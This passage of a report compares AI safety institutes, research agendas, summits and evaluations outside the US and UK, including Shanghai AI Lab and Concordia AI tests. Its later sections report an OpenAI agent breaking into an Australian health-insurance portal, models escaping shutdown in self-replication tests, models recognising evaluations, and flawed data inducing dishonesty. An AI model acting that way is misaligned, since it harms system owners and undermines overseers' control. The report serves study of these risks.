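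None of those research topics is specifically Australian, but the institute's support for regulators is more local. It includes monitoring how AI affects Australian families and businesses and advising the agencies that enforce privacy, consumer and workplace law. Kate Conroy, the philosopher and air force reservist who heads the institute, plans to address both frontier risks and immediate harms to Australians, especially the most marginalised, according to the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making. The institute's location therefore seems to add tasks to a shared scientific agenda.

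On 18 June, soon after the institute opened, an OpenAI agent broke into a portal for health insurance statistics. Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* reported that the company took until September to inform the government. The government responded in November by announcing plans for a regulator and for mandatory rules on every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia. The plans would probably widen the institute's role. It would supply the regulator with technical expertise, according to *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis by the Australian law firm Piper Alderman. Companies would have to report incidents rapidly and allow independent evaluation of their models.

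Australia's institute was already open when the breach happened, so the breach cannot explain its creation, but the prime minister presented the regulator as a response to the breach. Under the proposal, distance from the hubs might not mean poorer access to models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that the British AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. Australian officials could have a stronger legal claim to access than their British counterparts if Parliament in Canberra passes the rules and if "independent evaluation" includes tests by the institute. Both conditions remain uncertain because the government has published no draft legislation.

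The other dedicated groups in the region mostly increase the number of people who can do the work. WhiteBox Research trains interpretability researchers in and around South-East Asia. Singapore's hub offers desks, talks and hackathons, and AI Safety Asia teaches civil servants and civil society leaders. This makes sense where there are few safety research jobs, although successful trainees may then have to move to a research hub elsewhere.

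Japan, South Korea and India are harder to describe from directories of safety organisations. The Korean companies LG AI Research and Naver reviewed the *International AI Safety Report*, as did Digital Futures Lab and the industry association NASSCOM from India, but none of the four has AI safety as its main purpose. Much of the safety work in these three countries, which are among Asia's largest economies, may take place inside companies, universities and the state, where a search for organisations with "safety" in their description would miss it.

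### Africa, Latin America and the Middle East

Segun and colleagues make the fullest case for why location should matter. They consider Africa distinct even from other marginalised regions because of its shared history of colonial rule and state-building after independence, and because it now lies between competing powers that own most of the technology. They therefore put sovereignty, meaning a region's control over its own digital infrastructure, near the centre of their agenda. They also worry that governments focused on technical safety will overlook social and economic effects, to which African countries are more exposed.

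They accept that frontier models pose risks everywhere, but expect the harm to be unevenly distributed. So they base their case for an African agenda more on who will be harmed and who will make the decisions than on any claim that the models behave differently in Africa.

Such work is hard to assign to one place. Seven of the 25 authors, including the first two, belong to the Global Center on AI Governance. Others work at universities in Cape Town and Kumasi or at South Africa's Human Sciences Research Council. Three list Oxford or Cambridge, one is at the University of Luxembourg, and one is at the International Development Research Centre, a Canadian state body. A directory that recorded only each author's main employer would place part of this African agenda in Oxford and Cambridge.

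Among organisations dedicated to AI safety, the ILINA Program trains African researchers and works on policy. The Equiano Institute contributed an author to the African agenda and reviewed the 2026 international report. Two less specialised bodies, the African Centre for Technology Studies in Kenya and Rwanda's Certa Foundation, also reviewed the report. None of these organisations is a technical safety laboratory. Segun and colleagues list shortages of computing power and technical capacity among Africa's main problems, and both would affect a laboratory sooner than a policy group.

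Argentina is an exception to the pattern that distant groups avoid technical work. FAIR does theoretical and experimental research there and treats frontier safety as both a social and a technical problem. A Spanish-language website, RiesgosIA.org, offers teaching material and a daily monitor of new safety papers. Elsewhere in Latin America, the international report had senior advisers at the Federal University of Pernambuco in Brazil and the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, but none of its 34 writers gave an affiliation in Latin America, Africa or the Middle East.

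ALTER, in Israel, combines theoretical research with work on governance. The Israel Democracy Institute and a centre for digital law also reviewed the report, as did an AI policy association in Türkiye and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates. Some of the region's capacity, like G42, is commercial and well funded, and would not appear in a list of charities.

### Government institutes outside the United States and United Kingdom

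Government institutes are easier to list than charities because most belong to a single network. The British AI Security Institute (2026) names ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

| Jurisdiction | Body | Status in 2026 | Network member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Australian AI Safety Institute | Open since June 2026 | Yes |
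| Canada | AI safety institute | Established after the 2023 summit | Yes |
| European Union | European AI Office | Part of the European Commission; helps to implement the AI Act | Yes |
| France | INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security | Established | Yes |
| Germany | AISI Deutschland | Started work in August 2026 | Not on the 2026 list |
| Japan | AI safety institute | Established after the 2023 summit | Yes |
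| Kenya | No dedicated institute in August 2025 | Takes part through the network | Yes |
| Singapore | AI safety institute | Established after the 2023 summit | Yes |
| South Korea | AI safety institute | Established after the 2023 summit | Yes |
| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute | Announced in January 2025 | No |
| China | China AI Safety and Development Association | A network of existing institutions | No |

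Membership of the network does not show that a country has an institute. Australia calls itself a founding member of the network, which dates from 2024, but opened its own institute about two years later. Kenya may have created an institute since August 2025, but its place on the British list is not enough to show that. The same problem affects Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count of ten other countries with organisations like the British AISI. Their source is the announcement of the network, which governments could agree to join when they had only officials to send.

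The network is also still coordinated centrally. It met in Vancouver, as the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources recorded, and later in San Diego and Seoul. After the San Diego meeting, it changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Similar research topics at two member institutes could therefore come from this shared programme, even if both governments made their decisions separately.

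Germany has adapted the institute model to its own administration. The government decided to create its institute on 8 June 2026. In *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) found that its scope was still unsettled that August. They argue for running it as a GmbH, a private limited company, because of pay and flexibility, and discuss where it should be located. The institute began work in Berlin at the end of the month without ceremony, according to dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026). For now, two agencies headquartered in Bonn form its core. Its Berlin location puts it close to the ministries it will advise.

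The ministries want the institute to help Germany catch up internationally, judge what advanced models mean for the country, and become more resilient. The head of the Federal Office for Information Security added the aim of digital sovereignty, which Segun and colleagues also stress for Africa. Germany and African countries differ greatly in wealth and technical capacity, but both are responding to the fact that foreign companies build most of the leading models.

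Language may affect the German institute's agenda. German uses one word, *Sicherheit*, for both safety and security, and the ministries divided the two meanings between the agencies. The Federal Office for Information Security will handle attacks and misuse. The Federal Network Agency will handle unintended faults, for which dpa-AFX gives the examples of a self-driving car that detects an obstacle too late and a medical system that misses a tumour. These are close to what engineers at Bosch would call safety. Loss of control doesn't fit clearly into either category, and dpa-AFX cites recent tests in which American companies' models broke into real computer systems as a case where the boundary is unclear. Chinese also uses one word for both meanings, which *Chinese AISI Counterparts* often has to translate as "safety/security".

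### Regional patterns and missing groups

Of the 19 safety organisations in the table of institutes, eight mainly work on policy, five do technical research, five train people or provide a community, and ALTER combines research with policy. Four of the eight policy groups are in France, Germany or Switzerland, and four of the five training and community groups are in Asia or Africa. The technical groups are in Canada, the Czech Republic, Australia and Argentina, and the list would include China if the table counted large state-backed institutes as safety organisations. With so few groups, one or two additions could change any of these patterns, except perhaps the concentration of policy work in Europe, which also appeared in the staff figures.

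These patterns are equally consistent with two explanations: groups go where they can find an audience or a host institution, or funders influence where they go. A donor who wants more researchers from Asia will pay for training there, and a donor interested in European law will pay for an office in Brussels. Directory entries record what a group does today but not the order of events, which we could use to distinguish between these explanations.

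The 30 civil society reviewers of the international report provide a rough test of what the map leaves out. At least nine are American or British, 18 are based mainly elsewhere, and the other three are hard to place. In March 2026 the map listed four of the nine but only three of the 18: SaferAI, Good Ancestors and AI Safety Asia. Much of that gap reflects the map's scope, since a map of AI safety wouldn't be expected to include organisations such as the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences. Five of the 18 have a clear focus on safety, and the map omits two of them, the Gradient Institute and the Equiano Institute.

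The map also omits general institutes. It includes the Krueger lab but not Mila, which houses it, and has no entry for Inria, the ELLIS Institute Tübingen or Shanghai AI Lab. Concordia AI appears only as the publisher of its newsletter. Among government bodies, the map lists the British and American institutes, the European AI Office and two Chinese organisations, but not the institutes of Canada, Japan, Singapore or South Korea. All four governments publish at least some material in English, so language cannot fully explain the omissions. The map's readers may have had less contact with institutes that rarely hire from their community.

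## Published agendas compared

AI safety agendas cover much the same core risks wherever their authors work. Those from Singapore, Beijing and a group of mainly African researchers all include misuse, loss of control and unreliable systems. They differ in which other risks they add and in how they rank the risks. The mainly African group adds the most, including electronic waste and dependence on foreign technology companies. A Chinese ministry's think tank accepts loss of control as a risk but ranks it below data leaks from chatbots. The overlap is weaker evidence of worldwide agreement than it looks, because a small group of people wrote or advised on several of these agendas.

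### How the texts came about

Two of the other texts draw directly on the *International AI Safety Report*, so its origins matter most. Governments nominate its advisory panel, while different groups write and staff the report. *国际人工智能安全报告* (Bengio, 2025), the Chinese summary of the first edition, lists the nominees of 30 governments, whose choices vary widely. Canada chose its chief science adviser, India a professor at one of its institutes of technology, Japan someone from Sony, and Kenya an official from its digital ministry. China chose Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, also nominated members.

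The governments of 29 countries nominated panel members for 2026. The United States did not, although American universities employ several of the writers. The panel gives only technical feedback. According to Bengio and colleagues, the writers have full discretion over the content, and the chair has ultimate responsibility for it. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda nominated panel members, so African governments could comment on a draft, but none of the writers worked at an African institution.

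The British AISI supplies most of the secretariat and the British Crown owns the copyright, so the comparison below uses the 2026 edition to represent the hubs. It does so imperfectly, because its chair works in Montreal and it makes no policy recommendations. A research agenda written entirely inside the hubs would be a better basis for comparison.

The *Singapore Consensus*, a list of research priorities, began as a draft based on the *International AI Safety Report* and 13 other frameworks. A planning committee of eight prepared the draft for a conference on AI safety that Singapore hosted in April 2025. More than 100 participants from 11 countries attended, and the text went through several rounds of changes in response to their comments (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025). Five of the 13 frameworks carry the name of an institution, all American or British: the British AISI, Anthropic, Google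 DeepMind, OpenAI and the American standards agency NIST. The other eight carry the names of their lead authors. Participants from other countries could amend the draft, but its contents came largely from the United States and United Kingdom.

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) revised the text after a second meeting, held in May 2026 with participants from 13 countries. The committee in charge had grown from eight members to 14. The number from American institutions rose from three to four, and the number from Chinese institutions rose from two to five. The three lead writers came from Harvard, Cambridge and Concordia AI in Beijing. Four of the seven secretariat members were staff of Singapore's media and technology regulator.

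*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* is a white paper written without a conference or government panel. Segun and colleagues rely on news reports, policy documents and the Global Index on Responsible AI, which the lead authors' centre publishes. They call the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* the "gold standard" in the field and group the risks they discuss under its three headings.

The two Chinese texts come from bodies close to the state. CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, published its safety report in late 2025. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, a commentary by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, links the report's four authors to CAICT, an industry alliance, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security. The four draw freely on foreign work, including a German paper on jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards)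 and Stanford's annual index of AI progress. The preface to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) links AI safety to a government plan of August 2025 to spread AI through the economy, and argues that industry can grow sustainably only if safety is at the core of development.

The second Chinese text is the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) from TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity. It was meant to put into practice the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's proposal for international rules. A second version followed in September 2025. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), its contributors came from the national computer emergency centre, leading laboratories, universities and companies including Alibaba and Huawei. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* interprets the annual updates as a way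 for China's internet regulator to keep its influence without issuing new binding law.

These texts share contributors. Bengio sat on both Singapore committees. Stephen Casper, a lead writer in Singapore in 2026, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, who helped coordinate the writing of the second *Consensus*, both belong to the international report's writing group. Zeng Yi was on the report's first panel and took part in the 2025 Singapore conference. Stephanie Kasaon is an author of the African agenda and contributed to the 2026 *Consensus*. If six texts name the same danger, perhaps only three or four groups have judged it independently.

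### Seven risks in six texts

The table scores each text on seven risks. "Yes" means the text gives the risk its own heading or names it as a priority. "Partly" means the risk appears under another subject, and "no" means it is neither a heading nor a stated priority. The scores for CAICT and TC260 are based on English-language accounts, and "unclear" marks risks that those accounts do not cover.

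| Risk | Singapore 2025 | Singapore 2026 | African agenda 2025 | CAICT 2025 | TC260 2024–2025 | International report 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Partly: military systems | Yes, ranked medium to low | Yes | Yes |
| Reliability and bias | Yes, mainly reliability | Yes, mainly reliability | Yes | Partly: false answers | Yes | Partly: bias left out |
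| Jobs | Partly | Partly | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
| Elections | Partly: misinformation | Partly: misinformation | Yes | Partly: low-quality content | Partly: "cognitive" risks | Partly: manipulation |
| Environment | No | No | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | No |
| Dependence on foreign suppliers | No | No | Yes | Unclear | Partly: supply chains | No |

The international report and the African agenda both have a chapter on labour markets, although the chapters concern different workers, so coverage of jobs is a poor indicator of a text's origin. Environmental harm and foreign dependence distinguish the texts better, because only the African agenda treats both as safety risks in their own right.

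Some of the gaps reflect the type of document more than where its authors work. Both editions of the *Singapore Consensus* cover technical research on general-purpose AI and exclude policy research, which leaves little room for a programme on electronic waste or cloud contracts. The African agenda can be compared more fairly with the 2026 international report, since both catalogue risks. The differences between these two are smaller, but some remain. The report's editors left out environmental harm partly to complement a new United Nations scientific panel that can cover it.

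The omission of foreign dependence probably has another cause. The aim of both Singapore texts is to identify "areas of mutual interest", meaning work that rivals can share with little disadvantage to themselves, as competing aircraft makers share accident data. Dependence on foreign suppliers does not qualify, because the suppliers earn revenue from the same dependence that puts their customers at risk. The 2026 contributors included people from OpenAI, Microsoft, Alibaba and Huawei, and a consensus that needs suppliers' agreement is unlikely to list reliance on them as a danger, wherever the meeting is held.

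*AI Safety Governance Framework*, a summary of the first version of TC260's framework by the consultancy Asia Growth Partners, lists supply chains among the risks, alongside bias, weak robustness, training data and computing infrastructure. SESEC, a European project on Chinese standards, reports in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025) that the second version kept this structure but classified the risks more finely and added principles for grading them. The Chinese and African agendas both reflect some dependence on foreign technology, but China also has large technology companies of its own, which African regulators count among the foreign suppliers they worry about.

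The host's influence on the *Singapore Consensus* appears more in its tone and emphasis than in its list of risks. Both editions present safety research as a way to let people "embrace AI with confidence" and to leave room for innovation. A companion report to the second edition sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The principles include giving an agent no more access than it needs and making sure it can be interrupted. The report also presents doubts about safety as a barrier to adoption. A small trading state that wants to use other countries' models has good reason to take this approach, though companies that sell agents would welcome it anywhere.

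The biggest change between the two editions is that society's ability to withstand AI-related harm became a fourth main area in 2026, beside risk assessment, development and control. In 2025 it was one topic under monitoring and control. The change has little to do with any country. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues attribute it to a growing number of incidents, which showed that prevention was not enough. They also give new weight to sexual images made without consent and to suicides in which chatbots played a part. These incidents happened between the two meetings, which is enough to explain their inclusion without a change in the committee.

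### Loss of control: one phrase, several meanings

Loss of control does not mean the same thing in all the texts, so they agree on it less than the table suggests. In both Singapore editions, it covers AI systems that undermine human control and people who hand over control themselves. Under its heading on militarisation, abuse and loss of control, the African agenda discusses drones that kill civilians by accident, militants who might seize AI-enabled weapons, and terrorist groups that make propaganda with open models, but not AI systems that resist their operators.

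In Chinese texts on AI, a warning about "loss of control" may refer to something much more common than a system that evades its developers. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) finds no established definition of the term for AI in Chinese literature. Working from the ordinary sense of the word, it identifies two aspects: a thing stops working according to rules or human wishes, and people lose the ability to manage it. A machine that merely breaks down could fit the first.

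CAICT links loss of control to artificial general intelligence and machine self-awareness. According to AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, CAICT sets its priorities by weighing how severe a harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology is. It gives top priority to severe and likely harms that already occur. Data leaks from customer-service chatbots in some industries are a medium priority because they are likely but less serious. Loss of control is a medium-to-low priority because CAICT considers it extremely severe but unlikely soon, and the technology immature. CAICT still calls for long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

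Such a ranking depends heavily on the rule used to produce it. If CAICT multiplied severity by probability, a catastrophe could rank first even at a low probability. By counting technological maturity separately, CAICT marks down distant risks twice, since an immature technology is usually also unlikely to cause harm soon. An organisation that advises a ministry on current industry has reason to use this rule, and someone in London with the same job might well choose it too.

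There is less disagreement about the facts. Both editions of the Singapore Consensus say that current systems lack the capabilities for a full loss of control, and the 2025 edition notes that experts disagree widely about the next several years. The July 2026 edition reports stronger warning signs. It describes behaviour that undermines oversight, such as models recognising when they are being tested, as a major practical problem for safety testing, and it makes loss of control one of seven policy areas for research. CAICT published eight months earlier, in November 2025, before much of this evidence was available, which may explain some of the difference in urgency.

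The number of Chinese members on the Singapore committee rose from two to five. If Chinese institutions generally shared CAICT's view, this should have pushed loss of control down the list, but it did not. This is only a rough check, because the organisers had probably invited people who cared about the subject. The new members included Brian Tse of Concordia AI and Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab, and Zhou had already warned publicly about severe risks. The result therefore reflects who attends such meetings more than the views of Chinese institutions in general.

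Other Chinese texts from the same months differ in emphasis. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found growing concern in TC260's second framework about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. In November 2025 an expert committee of the World Internet Conference, which China's internet regulator organises, published a report that Zeng Yi led with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge. It warned of dangers to human survival and proposed early warnings and emergency procedures under the United Nations. But official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI, according to AI Safety in China. Three bodies close to the Chinese state gave the same risk different weights within about three months, which counts against the idea that a country has one agenda.

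CAICT's report does not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear misuse. The newsletter calls this surprising because CAICT's president had stressed these dangers before. In the same week, the Chinese government warned about AI and dual-use chemicals in a white paper on arms control. Chinese officials and experts are clearly thinking about the subject, so the omission may reflect a division of work between government bodies.

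The influence of Chinese law and politics is clearest in what developers must prove. CAICT observes that Chinese and foreign safety tests use similar methods, but foreign tests emphasise frontier risks and malicious intent, while Chinese tests emphasise compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. CAICT's own tests have become narrower. Its first benchmark, in April 2024, covered topics such as a model's desire for power and hostility to humanity. ChinAI points out that the update for early 2025 reported only on hallucination (confident false answers).

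Some of TC260's work has also moved towards everyday use. SESEC's *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines* (2026) describes a May 2026 document on personal information, automated decisions, labels for AI content and intellectual property. The document is mainly meant to help companies, especially small ones, follow existing rules, and it creates no new rules. A national standards committee has to serve thousands of businesses that will never train a frontier model, which may explain why its agenda is broader than a small safety organisation's.

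### What the African authors add

Under malicious use, Segun and colleagues describe OpenAI's ban on accounts that a self-described youth organisation had used to produce comments about Ghana's presidential election. They also describe fraudsters in Ghana who imitate relatives' voices or faces to steal mobile money, and deepfake abuse of women in politics and journalism. Researchers in Singapore covered deepfake abuse of these women more fully a year later.

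Their section on foreign influence has no counterpart in the other texts. It cites Huawei's plan to spend $430 million on African data centres, a $1 billion programme by Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 in Kenya, and a 2020 allegation, denied by China, that China had used cameras to spy on the African Union's headquarters. They write that they do not want to label any country as malicious, but they worry that African governments could become unable to check or replace systems they rely on.

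The paper argues that AI threatens a route to development as well as individual jobs. Kenya has almost two million digital workers, and outsourced office work brings about $200 million into Ghana's economy. If companies in rich countries automate their call centres, they will have less reason to send this work abroad. The paper cites the telecoms group MTN, whose virtual assistant has already affected how many call-centre staff it needs. The 2026 international report also covers labour markets, but a worker in Nairobi could lose a job because of a decision by a company in another country and have no claim on that country's welfare system.

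The environmental concerns discussed are water use by data centres in countries already short of water and the dumping of old electronics. The Agbogbloshie site in Accra receives an estimated 15,000 tons of electronic waste, and only 11 African countries have a law or policy on such waste.

The evidence varies in quality. The Ghanaian election case rests on OpenAI's own account of what it found. The source cited for the claim that AI-altered audio spread during Kenya's 2022 election is a BBC article whose headline is about misinformation over academic qualifications. Nigeria's request for access to delete posts on Twitter and the spying allegation both concern digital technology in general and would be problems without AI. The figures on electronic waste cover all discarded equipment, and worldwide volumes rose by 82 percent between 2010 and 2022, before the boom in generative AI. Together,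 these examples are good evidence that African institutions are vulnerable but weaker evidence that frontier AI is the cause.

The five-point plan is narrower than the list of risks:

1. Base AI policy on human rights, with legal safeguards and a say for affected communities.
2. Set up an African AI safety institute to test locally developed models, study regional risks and obtain enough computing power to evaluate frontier models.
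3. Teach the public about AI through schools, online courses and media campaigns.
4. Build an early-warning system for deepfakes and disinformation, with tests in more than 25 African languages.
5. Hold an annual African Union forum on AI safety and security, with an initial mandate of at least ten years.

The third and fourth points mostly concern false or manipulative content. The fifth addresses foreign dependence by proposing that the forum negotiate with global technology companies on behalf of African users. No point deals specifically with electronic waste, water or lost call-centre work, although the first promises to protect the people most exposed to economic harm. Disinformation and weak bargaining power therefore seem to be the practical priorities, and the other local risks serve more to justify the agenda than to direct its work.

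The plan's safety institute follows a model that Britain and the United States started, while its annual forum comes from the African Union's own 2024 AI strategy. African governments have little capacity at present, but little of the plan depends on it because the plan is meant to increase that capacity.

### Does leaving out local risks weaken global rules?

Segun and colleagues argue that rules written without African perspectives may fail to address the problems African countries face, especially economic and social harm. They add that African governments and donors are promoting AI as a fast route to development, so safety questions will arise as the systems are introduced.

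The usual reply is that all countries share frontier risks. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues write that misuse or malfunction in one place can cause harm anywhere, which gives every country an interest in the same research. A safeguard that stops a model from helping to make a pathogen protects people in Nigeria as well as the United States. The African authors dispute only that the effects will be equal.

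Both sides can be right because they are partly discussing different rules. For a shared risk such as biological misuse, local knowledge can improve a common rule without changing its purpose. For example, a model might refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in Swahili or Oromo. The 2026 *Consensus* lists safety tests across many languages as an unsolved problem, which amounts to accepting part of the African case. Local knowledge also matters for cyberattacks, because the *Consensus* predicts that new hacking abilities will spread quickly through open models, and African government websites often have weak defences. As such risks spread more widely, global rules have to take more account of the places least able to withstand them.

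A rule about dangerous capabilities is no worse for leaving out electronic waste or cloud dependence, but it does nothing about those problems. Whether that matters depends on whether somebody else is dealing with them. The new United Nations panel gives the international report a reason to leave out the environment, but there is no equally obvious place to deal with foreign dependence. A body that includes both the United States and China would struggle to address it, which is an argument for a regional forum.

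Low use of AI complicates the argument further. Bengio and colleagues estimate that fewer than 10 percent of people use AI across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. People who do not use chatbots cannot receive bad medical advice directly from them, so some harms from malfunction will be smaller there for now, but deepfakes and automated fraud also reach non-users. The Singapore paper acknowledges that it was drafted in English with contributors from only some parts of the world, and that billions of people do not use generative AI at all.

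### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The international AI summits offer a second comparison, because each had a different host. Only the first, Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, had "safety" in its title. South Korea hosted the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, France the AI Action Summit in February 2025, and India the AI Impact Summit in February 2026.

The subjects changed more gradually than the titles. The Bletchley declaration singled out misuse, control problems and cybersecurity in frontier AI, but it also recognised effects on human rights, fairness and privacy. The Paris statement shifted the emphasis. CCID (2025), a Chinese state research institute, summarises it as committing to open, inclusive and ethical AI and warning against concentrated markets.

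India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote in a foreword to the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* that for India and the Global South, safety was closely tied to inclusion and the readiness of institutions. He called for fair access to computing power and data. He described concentration of power as one of the subjects the edition reviewed, although no chapter has that title. His British counterpart, Kanishka Narayan, wrote about trust, adoption and security. The two forewords introduce the same evidence, but each minister chose the themes that suited his government.

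The signatories changed too. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed at Bletchley. Ten countries and the European Union signed the Seoul declaration, which came from a smaller session of leaders, so the drop is weak evidence of declining interest in the subject. The wider agenda in Paris attracted more governments, with sixty-one countries signing, but the United States and Britain, which contain the hubs, no longer signed.

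Changes of government explain part of that loss. The United States signed at Bletchley under President Biden and refused in Paris three weeks after President Trump took office. The new administration opposed international limits on AI and would probably have rejected a similar text from any host. Britain's new Labour government, formed in July 2024, objected that the Paris statement was too vague about global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The hosts were largely responsible for the statement's content, so the agenda itself seems to have mattered more in the British case.

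Domestic politics also pushed the word "safety" out of favour inside the hubs. The British AISI replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in the same month as the Paris summit, and the change of summit host cannot explain that renaming. The Labour government in London dropped the word to stress crime and national security, while the organisers in Paris dropped it to stress investment and inclusion.

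The *International AI Safety Report* became narrower between its first edition, published just before the Paris summit, and its second, published just before the New Delhi summit, whose agenda was widening to cover inclusion and development. Bengio chaired both editions. If the host country had shaped the report as strongly as it shaped the summit, the New Delhi edition should have been the broader one. Hosts appear to have had much more influence over what governments discussed and signed than over what the scientists wrote for them.

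## Technical tests done outside the hubs

The best-known safety tests from outside the hubs mostly repeat British and American experiments. Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI in Beijing test models for hacking skill, help with biological weapons, deception and loss of control, using some tools and question sets from abroad. The models they test are more distinctive than the risks they test for. Local knowledge matters more in a joint exercise by government AI safety institutes, in which native speakers judged how models handled harmful requests in ten languages.

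### Shanghai AI Lab's tests of frontier models

In July 2025 Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published a framework for managing the risks of frontier models. It sets two thresholds for each risk: a red line that marks an intolerable outcome, and a yellow line that gives early warning of a scenario that could lead to one. Developers can release a model in the green zone, below both lines, and need only keep monitoring it. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model reaches the red zone, its developer should suspend development or deployment until the risk is low enough.

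Testers decide where to draw the lines by considering where a model runs, who might cause harm with it, and what it can do. In one hacking test, the model runs on an isolated computer with standard attack tools and internet access. The imagined attacker knows some security and wants to work faster. The relevant capabilities include coding, reasoning, and knowledge of computer security.

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applies this method to 18 models: nine American, eight Chinese and one French. Thirteen are open-weight, and the five closed models are all American. An update under the same title by Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) covers 13 newer models, eight Chinese and five American, and revises the tests for five of the seven risks.

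| Risk | Zones in July 2025 | Findings added in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | All models green | Limited success on harder tasks |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yellow not ruled out for most models | Not updated |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models yellow | Newer reasoning models are more persuasive |
| Deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | A little flawed training data can make a model dishonest in unrelated fields |
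| Uncontrolled AI research | All models green | Agents that store memories and tools can pick up unsafe habits |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | A few models escape when threatened with shutdown |
| Collusion between agents | No zone assigned | Not updated |

No model crossed a red line in 2025. Newer models nevertheless had lower safety scores than older ones on hacking, persuasion and collusion.

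Most of the design would be familiar to a researcher in London. The lab tested agents' general skills on Inspect, software written by the British AISI. It cites Google for the distinction between a model that helps a human hacker and one that attacks alone. To test for the first kind, it used CyBench, a set of 40 professional-level tasks in which a model must break into a system and find a hidden string of text. The lab also used its own OpenCompass platform, and some of its computer security questions are in both Chinese and English. Its guiding principle, the "AI-45° Law", is that capability and safety should rise together, like a line at 45 degrees. This principle affects how the lab presents its results more than which experiments it runs.

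The timing of the update also suggests that the Shanghai researchers follow the same science as their peers elsewhere. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, launched on 28 January 2026. By 15 February, Liu and colleagues had published a test of whether agents became less safe after taking in other agents' posts there, and found no sign that they did. Their work on deception builds on a 2025 paper by Jan Betley and colleagues, who found that training a model on bad examples in one narrow field can make it misbehave in others. In the Shanghai experiments, dishonesty spread when just 1 to 5 percent of the training samples were flawed.

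The finding on hacking now looks outdated. Liu and colleagues added 17 scenarios to the lab's own test of unaided attacks, bringing the total to 32. The models had limited success, and the researchers concluded that the threat of advanced autonomous attacks remained low. But they tested only models available by 31 January 2026. Less than five months later, an OpenAI agent broke into the Australian portal for health insurance statistics.

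The self-replication results need similar caution. The test required an agent to keep a service running while its copies were being shut down. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found an effective escape in 70 percent of runs and Claude Sonnet 4 in 40 percent, while most models completed the early steps but got no further. Both Claude models are on the 2025 list, and the number of variants tested, 21, matches that list, so the results are probably no guide to the 13 newer models.

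Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker might get more out of a model than they did. In some areas they had no studies of how much a model helps a real person, so they relied on its test scores. A green zone therefore means a model did not show a dangerous ability under these conditions. Testers in the hubs face the same difficulty.

### Concordia AI's risk monitor

A single evaluation goes out of date quickly, as the hacking result did, so Concordia AI runs a platform that publishes repeated results for many companies' models. Its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered 15 developers and four areas: hacking, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Each model gets a capability score, a safety score and a Risk Index. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that, over the previous year, the highest index reached by any model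 rose by 31 percent for hacking, 38 percent for biological risks, 17 percent for chemical risks and 50 percent for loss of control.

The more detailed scores show where protection was weak. On a test of 31 ways to get round a model's safeguards, only 40 percent of models scored above 80. On a biological test, just 15 percent of models refused more than 80 percent of harmful questions, while 35 percent refused fewer than 20 percent. Only four models scored above 80 for honesty. Reasoning models were much more capable than others but about equally safe.

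The Chinese monitor did not obviously favour Chinese companies. Two American model families, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, had consistently low risk in all four areas. The biological index of Hunyuan, a model family from the Chinese company Tencent, rose steeply. The American Grok models also did badly, with a sharp rise in loss-of-control risk.

On 29 May 2026, Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China, reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety on loss of control had stagnated. Concordia launched a second version of the platform in Shanghai on 19 July. In August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. This increase was much larger than the yearly rises of 17 to 50 percent in the first report, but it coincided with the new version of the platform, and a change in how Concordia calculates the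 index could account for some of it.

The split between misuse and loss of control is plausible. A developer can collect harmful requests and train a model to refuse them, but it is harder to list every way a model might deceive its operators. Liu and colleagues had the same problem in Shanghai, where safety reminders gave agents only superficial protection and cleaner training data only partly reduced deception. Their study is not fully independent of Concordia's work, because the two organisations wrote the underlying framework together. Concordia's first report also used honesty as an early indicator of loss of control, but a model can be dishonest in conversation without being able to escape control.

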